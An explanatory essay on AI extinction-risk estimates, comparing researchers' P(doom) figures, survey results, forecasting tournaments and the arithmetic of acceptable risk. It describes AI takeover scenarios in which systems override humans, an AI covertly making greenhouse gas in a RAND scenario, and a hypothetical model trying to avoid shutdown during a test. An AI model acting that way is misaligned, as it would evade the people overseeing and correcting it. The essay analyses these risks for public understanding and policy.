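# Agreeing to avoid extinction while disagreeing about how much AI risk to accept

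## What is agreed and what the agreement leaves open

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe that it could kill every human being, while others think this is so unlikely that it should hardly affect policy. Almost everyone in the debate cares whether humanity survives, yet their proposals range from banning further progress to racing for the lead. They disagree about how likely extinction is, how much risk of it is acceptable, and how much growth, longer life, security or national advantage people should give up to reduce that risk.

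On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data), resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had earlier worked at its competitor OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*,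 he called the risk from present models low and said that he feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

On the 10th, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He answered, "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). He said the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it did not "win AI", and he put its lead over China at about a year.

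None of the three wants humanity to end. Trump wants to keep the lead, Hubinger stayed in his job, and Coxon left the industry and wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. The split between Coxon and Hubinger is more surprising because they barely disagree about the danger. Coxon explained why his former colleagues carry on: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, gave a similar account in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*, citing commercial incentives and competition from less cautious developers. So a person can think the risk is above 10%, hate it, and still stay in his job because he doubts that leaving would reduce it.

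### The sentence of 2023

Hubinger's and Coxon's employers had already endorsed a common goal. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts and public figures to sign. It calls for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed when the Center issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

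The 22-word statement gives no probability of extinction, so a signatory who puts the risk at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in two can both sign honestly. It also sets no level of risk at which signatories would stop building AI, and signing it did not commit anyone to losing a month of work or a dollar of revenue. The comparison with nuclear war does not settle these questions, because several governments that treat preventing nuclear war as a high priority still keep large arsenals, believing that disarming alone would leave them worse off.

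The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. An open letter from earlier that year had been specific, asking for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the one-sentence statement, which hardly had more nuance, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed. Altman could consistently take the risk very seriously and still think a six-month pause was a poor way to lower it. But an outsider can't tell from the signature alone whether he reasoned like that or signed simply because it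 was easy to do.

### What the words cover

Extinction means the death of all human beings, so a disaster that kills nine people in ten is not extinction. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar boundary in an early paper, *Existential risks*, which describes threats that could cause extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. Lasting loss of control to AI would count as an existential catastrophe. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the same week of September 2026, expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that in that case "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*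 quotes him among people worried about "doom". The outcome he describes would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. "Comparable" is vague, so people's figures can refer to different events. Hubinger's figure refers to the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a different event with no date. The two figures therefore don't show that Amodei is more than twice as worried as Hubinger. Survey answers also depend on wording. Smith (2026) notes in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that the median AI researcher in one large survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was phrased.

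The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of something worth 100, with a 10% chance of nothing, has an expected value of 90. When the stakes are very large, even small probabilities can greatly affect the total. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even a tiny reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe could plausibly have a very high expected value.

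A risk threshold is a stated limit on how probable a harm of a given severity may be before an activity must stop or change. Bostrom describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect them) and its probability. A threshold fixes the scope and intensity and then caps the probability. It must also specify what the cap applies to. "No more than a 1% chance of extinction" might apply to each new system or to the whole development of AI. If a company builds ten systems that each carry an independent 1% risk, it stays within a per-system limit, but the chance that at least one of them ends in extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

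### Three questions

The participants are answering at least three questions, often in one breath.

The likelihood of catastrophe is a question of fact, although nobody can answer it by counting past cases. Aaron Scher is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. He said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown, and names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. Scher and LeCun would disagree about policy even if they had the same attitude to risk.

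No experiment can determine how much risk is tolerable. Two people can agree that the risk of extinction is 10% and still differ over whether it is an outrage or a fair gamble. More data on AI systems will not settle their disagreement, because it is about what a chance of a better future is worth, or about who has the right to take such a chance on behalf of everyone else.

The agreement leaves open what people should give up and whether giving it up would lower the risk. A temporary ban on improving models would delay whatever good those models might do, and its effect on the risk would depend on who obeyed it. If one company stopped and three others carried on, some benefits would be delayed and the risk might not fall at all. Coxon is hopeful on this point because he thinks an AI attack that summer on the software platform Hugging Face made agreements among American companies on the pace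 of development more viable.

Trump's remarks show how hard it can be to infer the answers behind a policy. A few days after the exchange in Dallas he told a technology summit that talk of AI taking over the world was "a hoax", though he also said "we have to be careful", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. In November he said at a summit in Shenzhen that people should watch the risks of AI but avoid regulation that would hold the technology back, as Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reported. He gave no probability of extinction in any of these remarks. "Hoax" suggests that he thinks it is close to zero, but a president who put it at 5%, and thought defeat by China worse than a 5% chance of extinction, could adopt the same policy.

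### The break-even risk

A little algebra shows how probability and value combine. Suppose someone must decide whether to build a powerful system. If they build it, there is a probability p of extinction, which is worth zero. Otherwise, the result is worth V1. Not building it is worth V0, which is between zero and V1.

Going ahead then has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1 + p × 0, which is simply (1 − p) × V1. Abstaining is worth V0. Going ahead has the higher expected value when

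(1 − p) × V1 > V0.

Dividing both sides by V1 gives 1 − p > V0/V1, and so

p < 1 − V0/V1.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building have equal expected value. If success is worth 100, the break-even risk is 1% when abstaining is worth 99 and 30% when abstaining is worth 70. By this reasoning, someone who thinks success is a hundred times as good as abstaining has a break-even risk of 99% and should accept a 98% chance of killing everybody. Readers may take this as a discovery about AI or as a reason to distrust the reasoning, depending on their temperament.

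Setting extinction at zero fixes the bottom of the scale and doesn't imply that extinction is unimportant. A person who thinks extinction is worse than these numbers imply can raise V0 and V1 by the same amount. Adding 100 to both makes success worth 200 and abstaining 170. The gap between them is still 30, but the break-even risk falls from 30% to 15% because there is more to lose.

The formula also gives the same result for a given p, however anyone arrived at it. Axios points out that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, whereas an engineer might get 10% from a thousand trials of a valve.

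V0 needs the most care because it depends on what everyone else does. In an invented case, the first company to build superintelligence settles the outcome for the world. Success is worth 100 whoever achieves it, and a world in which all companies abstain is worth 95. A cautious company would run a 10% risk of extinction, and its rival a 12% risk. If the cautious company goes ahead and builds it first, the expected value is 90. If everyone stops, it is 95. If only the cautious company stops, the rival builds it and the expected value is 88. The cautious company should therefore want a general halt, but go ahead if there isn't one, even though its 10% risk is twice the 5% at which it would break even if stopping meant that nobody built superintelligence.

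Coxon attributes roughly this reasoning to his former colleagues, but it treats the rival's 12% risk as fixed. He told an interviewer that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners", as reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. If the cautious company's presence adds to that pressure, its withdrawal might let the rival slow down. If the rival's risk then fell to 8%, stopping alone would be worth 92 and would be better than going ahead. In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so his claim is a prediction about the race rather than a report of what he witnessed. Nobody has measured how much a rival speeds up when another company enters, and whether stopping is better than going ahead in this example depends on that.

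### Three people and two limits

Giving each person a probability and a limit shows how people who agree on survival can still make opposite decisions. The figures below are invented. They assume that abstaining would prevent the risk, so only the first two questions matter here.

| Person | Probability of extinction | Highest acceptable risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1% | Go ahead |
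| B | 10% | 1% | Stop |
| C | 10% | 30% | Go ahead |

A and C vote the same way for different reasons. A thinks the system is safe enough to meet a strict standard. C thinks it is about as dangerous as B does, but accepts the danger because of the benefits success would bring. All three could have signed the one-sentence statement from 2023.

An argument that changes one person's mind may not affect another's. Good evidence that the risk is 10% would bring A to B's position but would not move C, who already believes it. An argument that no decent society tolerates a 30% chance of killing everyone might persuade C, but it would not affect A, who already agrees. If B and C commission more research on AI systems to resolve their disagreement, they may learn a lot and still disagree, unless the research moves one of their risk estimates across a limit.

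If the limits came from the break-even formula, we could infer how much each person values success relative to abstaining. A limit of 1% fits a belief that success is only about 1% better than abstaining, and a limit of 30% fits a belief that it is about 43% better (100 against 70). But a limit need not come from expected value. B might think success is ten times as good as abstaining, which gives a break-even risk of 90%, and still hold to 1%. B's reason might be that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, or it might be consent. Coxon's objection that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" is about who decides, and it would still apply if p fell quite a lot. He also asked for "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists before anyone rushes the work of alignment, which is a burden of proof that doesn't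 specify a probability of extinction.

A defender of expected value will reply that a fixed limit ignores what is lost by refusing. B refuses to go ahead at a 2% risk, even though going ahead is worth 9.8 times as much as abstaining on B's own valuation. B can accept the arithmetic and still refuse, on the grounds that most of the people exposed to the gamble never agreed to it and that nobody will be left to compensate if it fails.

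## What published estimates of AI catastrophe measure

A, B and C, the invented people in the last table, each put a probability on the same event. Real people's P(doom) figures are usually for different events, with different outcomes, deadlines and assumptions about how people build AI in the meantime. Comparing the numbers alone therefore doesn't show whether two estimates conflict.

### Six statements side by side

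Hubinger's estimate is the clearest. In a post reproduced in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he put the chance that everybody will be dead by September 2036 at more than 10%. He attached no condition, so the figure presumably already allows for whatever governments and companies will do about the risk. It is only a lower bound, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both have posted it. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that this was his personal view and not an official estimate by Anthropic.

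Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a similar figure the same week, telling the BBC that a one-in-ten chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The number was already in the news, and his answer reads more like agreement with it than an independent estimate.

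Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he named no time horizon in the interview it cites. In a fuller statement, which Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* took from the Express, he blamed superintelligence and said that the danger comes mostly from what people do in the next few to ten years, but he did not say when the deaths would happen. Some years ago he concluded that the risk was between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it down. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, which gives 50%.

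Paul Christiano estimates the risk of a different event, AI takeover. In lectures from November 2026, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours republished, he defined it as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today and anyone who wanted to stop them would be powerless. He called the risk of a takeover within three years high. He said the risk would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he did not restate the three-year period when he gave that figure. He hopes the probability is much lower with realistic policy responses, though he still calls the risk "exceptionally high".

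Dario Amodei's 25% estimate is for a vaguely defined event, with no stated condition or date. At the low end, JLW Newsletter (2026) reports Yann LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%, with no time span, and says he called extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. The newsletter is a weaker source than a direct statement from LeCun.

| Person | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
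|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies from superintelligence | None for the deaths | None stated |
| Christiano | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Three years, from context | People build AI as fast as they can |
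| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
| LeCun | Less than 0.01% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |

### How the wording changes the number

Christiano and Irving both say roughly 50%, but Irving's claim is much grimmer. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and he leaves open that most would live. To get a probability of extinction from his figure, one has to multiply it by the chance that a takeover kills everyone, which he doesn't give. If that chance were one in five, the result would be 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate.

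Journalists often drop the distinction between extinction and other catastrophes. Chivers (2026) is headlined *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but it quotes Christiano on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Probability estimates rise quickly when catastrophe is defined more loosely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe.

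Press coverage also changes the time spans of estimates. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the 10% risk in "this decade", although the article itself correctly gives "within the next decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to the next football World Cup, less than four years away. Coxon had said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and the two men's remarks were probably conflated. The shorter period implies a much higher risk. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to only about 4% over the first four, while a 10% risk over four years, continued at the same rate, comes to about 23% over ten.

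The conditions attached to these estimates confuse people most. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk of extinction at 95% or more in 2025 (Zerkalo.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%* relays the interview). In October 2026 he said "more than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'*). He may not have become more hopeful, because the 95% had no deadline and assumed that humanity stays on its present course, while the later figure has a deadline and no such assumption. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a summit in Delhi that there was a one-in-three chance within ten years, then said "It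 depends on what we do next" (NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*), so it is unclear whether the one in three already accounts for what we do next.

An unconditional estimate mixes a view about AI with a view about politics. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 50% if companies race and 10% if they proceed carefully. One thinks a race is 80% likely, so their overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The other thinks a race is 20% likely and arrives at 18%, even though they agree about everything technical. The two conditional estimates are the useful ones for a government deciding whether to slow AI development, because the 40-point difference between them is how much proceeding carefully would reduce the risk. Few people who state a P(doom) give both.

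LeCun's and Hubinger's estimates of the risk of human extinction differ by more than a factor of a thousand, and differences in wording do not fully explain this gap. If LeCun's figure covers all future time, restricting it to ten years would widen the gap.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues and heard back from 2,778, or about 15%. The group carried out the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. For that round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports 19,874 invitations, a 10% response rate and 1,580 respondents in the analysis.

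The surveys' best-known question is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes three versions, which the group assigned at random. Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause this outcome, some the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and some the probability that AI advances would cause it within the next 100 years.

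In 2023 the general version drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes these figures for comparison with its own audience at Harvard. In the latest round the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median is the middle respondent's answer, while a minority with very high answers can pull the mean up. If five researchers say 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.2%. Someone whose limit was 15% would go ahead if they relied on the latest median and stop if they relied on the latest mean. The median better describes a typical researcher, while the mean gives every respondent's probability equal weight.

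Opinion has probably moved a little between the two rounds. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them raise their answers. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In the latest round, 51% did so across the three versions of the question combined.

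No survey round measures extinction separately. AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low. So none of these surveys supports the claim that "half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction."

The answers are also inconsistent. In 2023 the median answer to one of the two narrower versions was 10%, twice that for the general version, although a catastrophe from one cause, or within one century, cannot be more probable than a catastrophe from AI of any kind at any time. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is between groups rather than within any one person's answers. AI Impacts cites a more worrying result from Karger and colleagues, in which one set of respondents first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered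 in the form "1 in X". They gave probabilities of extinction nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who have not. This is a fair reply, but it would be more reassuring if someone had repeated the test on AI researchers.

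Worried people may have been keener to respond. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 20% rather than about 40%. AI Impacts has some evidence against a bias that large. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of such machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that people already worried about AI produced the result, but it also means that many respondents were guessing about something they had barely considered.

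Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, and he thought that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. The three versions quoted above contain no such assumption, so this objection doesn't apply to the best-known number. His doubt that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" does apply, and nobody asked them to justify their figures. Katja Grace, who leads the project, answered that it matters whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern, and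 that there should be at least one survey on this.

The surveys are mainly useful for showing that some people who work in AI take the danger seriously. They do not establish that the danger is 10%, or that respondents favor a common policy. Asked in the latest round what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

### Whether such numbers should count in policy

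The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They say a probability deserves trust if it comes from a suitable reference class, a model of the mechanism or a forecaster with a relevant track record, and that estimates of extinction by AI have none of these.

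A reference class is a set of similar past cases. An insurer can count accidents among millions of drivers, but there are no known cases of a civilization building superintelligence. A good model of the situation can make up for missing cases. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he knows the man is working through six busts of Napoleon to find a jewel hidden in one of them, and only the choice of bust is uncertain. Nobody has nearly as detailed an understanding of how an advanced AI would behave.

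Track records are little help with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated events and none of them happens. There was a 37% chance of that if 1% was right every time, and it was almost certain if the true figure was 0.01%. The record therefore barely helps distinguish the two figures, although for extinction the difference could decide the policy. Hubinger's estimate can't be checked either, because he thought everyone might well be alive in 2036, and if nobody is, no one will be left to check it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to claims of this sort in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* because nobody can prove or disprove them.

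The people who give the numbers concede much of this. Christiano told his audience that there is no quantitative model and no reference class, and that any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in The Irish Times, arguing that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". She compares one group of forecasters' 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 with another group's 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. These figures exaggerate the disagreement because they concern different events and different deadlines, but those differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 80.

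Breakthrough Journal published a related critique in November 2026 by two writers who claim no special knowledge of AI but have spent their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They recommend checking the pathway behind an estimate before trusting its precision. Their example is a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The critics ask why an AI that controlled that much industry could not also make more warheads. The question is a good one, and it shows how much such conclusions depend on the abilities the analyst assumes the AI has. The critics also argue that extinction is the wrong standard, since a war that killed hundreds of millions would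 be unthinkable anyway. Anyone who accepts this should expect higher probabilities, because catastrophes include extinction and many events short of it.

These are reasons not to put much trust in any particular figure, but nobody can avoid relying on one. AI Impacts replies to its critics that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, mostly unacknowledged ones. On the break-even formula, a government that lets companies build a system when the break-even risk is 5% is acting as if the probability were below 5%, whether or not any official has written that down. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, Richard Chappell similarly argues that someone who dismisses the danger either is confident that the probability is negligible or thinks people should ignore one that isn't negligible. The confident sceptic has also made an estimate, and a low estimate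 such as LeCun's 0.01% has no better reference class than Hubinger's 10%.

Someone who objects to accepting AI risk because nobody consented to it may not need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, or may need only to believe that it isn't zero. But anyone who defends a decision by its expected results needs at least a rough estimate.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, and a range is often enough to make a decision. B, in the earlier table, would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction, and C would accept up to 30%. If the risk is between 10% and 90%, as Irving first put it, B should stop and doesn't need to know whether it is 20% or 60%. C's limit falls inside that range, so C needs a better estimate or another way to decide. If the risk is instead between LeCun's 0.01% and Hinton's 10%, C can go ahead, and B needs a better estimate or another way to decide.

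B might then take the middle of the range, as Irving does, but the middle depends on the scale. For a range of 10% to 90%, the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric mean (the square root of the two ends multiplied together) is 30%, and B would stop given either figure. For a range of 0.01% to 10%, the average is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.3%. B would stop given the first figure and go ahead given the second, and B has no reason from the range alone to prefer either.

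## Why informed people reach different probabilities

LeCun and Hubinger would probably still give very different probabilities if they answered the same question with the same deadline. This may be because they know different things. But people who have shared their evidence and argued about it for weeks also disagree about AI. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out such disagreement between ideally rational people.

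### Aumann's theorem

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* states a theorem that rational people with identical priors and common knowledge of each other's posteriors and rationality must have identical posteriors.

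In an invented case, Ann and Bob both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Each runs a separate private test that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Ann's test raises an alarm, so she moves to 80%. Bob's doesn't, so he moves to 20%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer the other's test result without discussing the tests. The two results are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so both go back to 50%.

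Little of this holds for real arguments about AI. Nobody can work backwards from an estimate of "more than 10%" to the evidence behind it. People also don't share priors, and *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption that they do problematic in practice. Ann also has to believe that Bob read his test properly, because she can learn very little from his 20% if she thinks he is careless. Many people on each side of the AI debate think the other side has misread the evidence.

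### Different starting points

The effect of priors is easiest to see in odds. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose researchers discover something that is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies everyone's odds by five. Someone who started at 0.1% moves to odds of 5 to 999, or about 0.5%, and someone who started at 20% moves to 5 to 4, or about 56%.

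Both have responded correctly to the same discovery, and the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55. More evidence would eventually bring them together. After four independent discoveries of this strength, they would be at about 38% and 99%. They could agree on policy sooner. A, the invented person who put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and would accept 1%, would have an estimate above that limit after two discoveries. But waiting for more evidence is risky, because it might take the catastrophe itself to persuade everyone.

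People can also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose a company reports that a model tried to avoid shutdown during a test. One reader thinks this result is five times more likely if AI is dangerous than if it isn't. Another thinks the test would have led a harmless model to do the same, and doesn't change their estimate. A third is reassured that the company caught the behavior. Publishing more tests of this kind could move the three readers' estimates further apart.

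### Arguments with many steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the case for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps. The first is whether people will be able to build sufficiently capable systems, and the last is whether the resulting loss of human power would amount to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives the probability of the conclusion, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened.

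As an illustration, someone who thinks each of the six steps is likely, at 0.8, gets a product of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who thinks each step is a toss-up, at 0.5, gets 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. The two don't sound very far apart in conversation, but their conclusions differ by a factor of about 17.

The number of steps in an estimate also affects the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four component probabilities, and multiplying four steps at 0.8 gives 41%. Its scenarios use components that fit the totals well-known experts had already announced, and it describes them as "rough numerical guesses". Anyone can choose components to match a total, so a detailed breakdown isn't necessarily better evidence than the total alone.

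It is also easy to underestimate the overall probability by multiplying your average probabilities for each step. Suppose you think there is an even chance that all six steps have a probability of 0.8 and an even chance that they all have a probability of 0.5. Your average for each step is 0.65, and 0.65⁶ is about 7.5%. The correct overall probability is the average of 0.8⁶ (26%) and 0.5⁶ (1.6%), which is about 14%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because it ignores that you should become more confident about the later steps if the first few come true.

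The same arithmetic can also support pessimism. If survival requires six safeguards to work and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 74%. Whether to count the steps to disaster or the steps to safety depends on whether disaster or safety is the default, and much of the disagreement is about that.

### Paying people to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether discussion would bring estimates closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and took 169 participants through four stages of deliberation. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite payments for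 persuading others.

By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, the figure that Véliz quoted. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports these figures and the estimates for the wider category of AI-caused catastrophe, which were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. All four figures cover AI alone. Estimates of extinction from any cause are higher because they also include nuclear war, engineered diseases and every other risk. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for those other causes, but the gap was much wider for AI.

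By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

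The worried experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about the speed of AI, but that doesn't show they were right about the risk. On those averages, the results were about two and a half times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', so someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now lean towards the experts on that subject. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had been too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A person can accept that faster progress makes powerful AI likely sooner without thinking that powerful AI would kill everyone.

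### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

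The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics did background reading on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
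|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

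The definition of existential catastrophe was narrow. It covered only extinction and a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. It excluded a permanent AI takeover that left a billion prosperous people alive. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, so the lower estimate was not a sign of optimism.

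Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but several attributed the change to events outside the project. Three cited the response from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination seemed more likely after most of the leading figures signed a public statement, presumably the *Statement on AI Risk*. That public agreement on avoiding extinction may therefore have changed one forecaster's estimate more than eight weeks of debate changed most of the others'.

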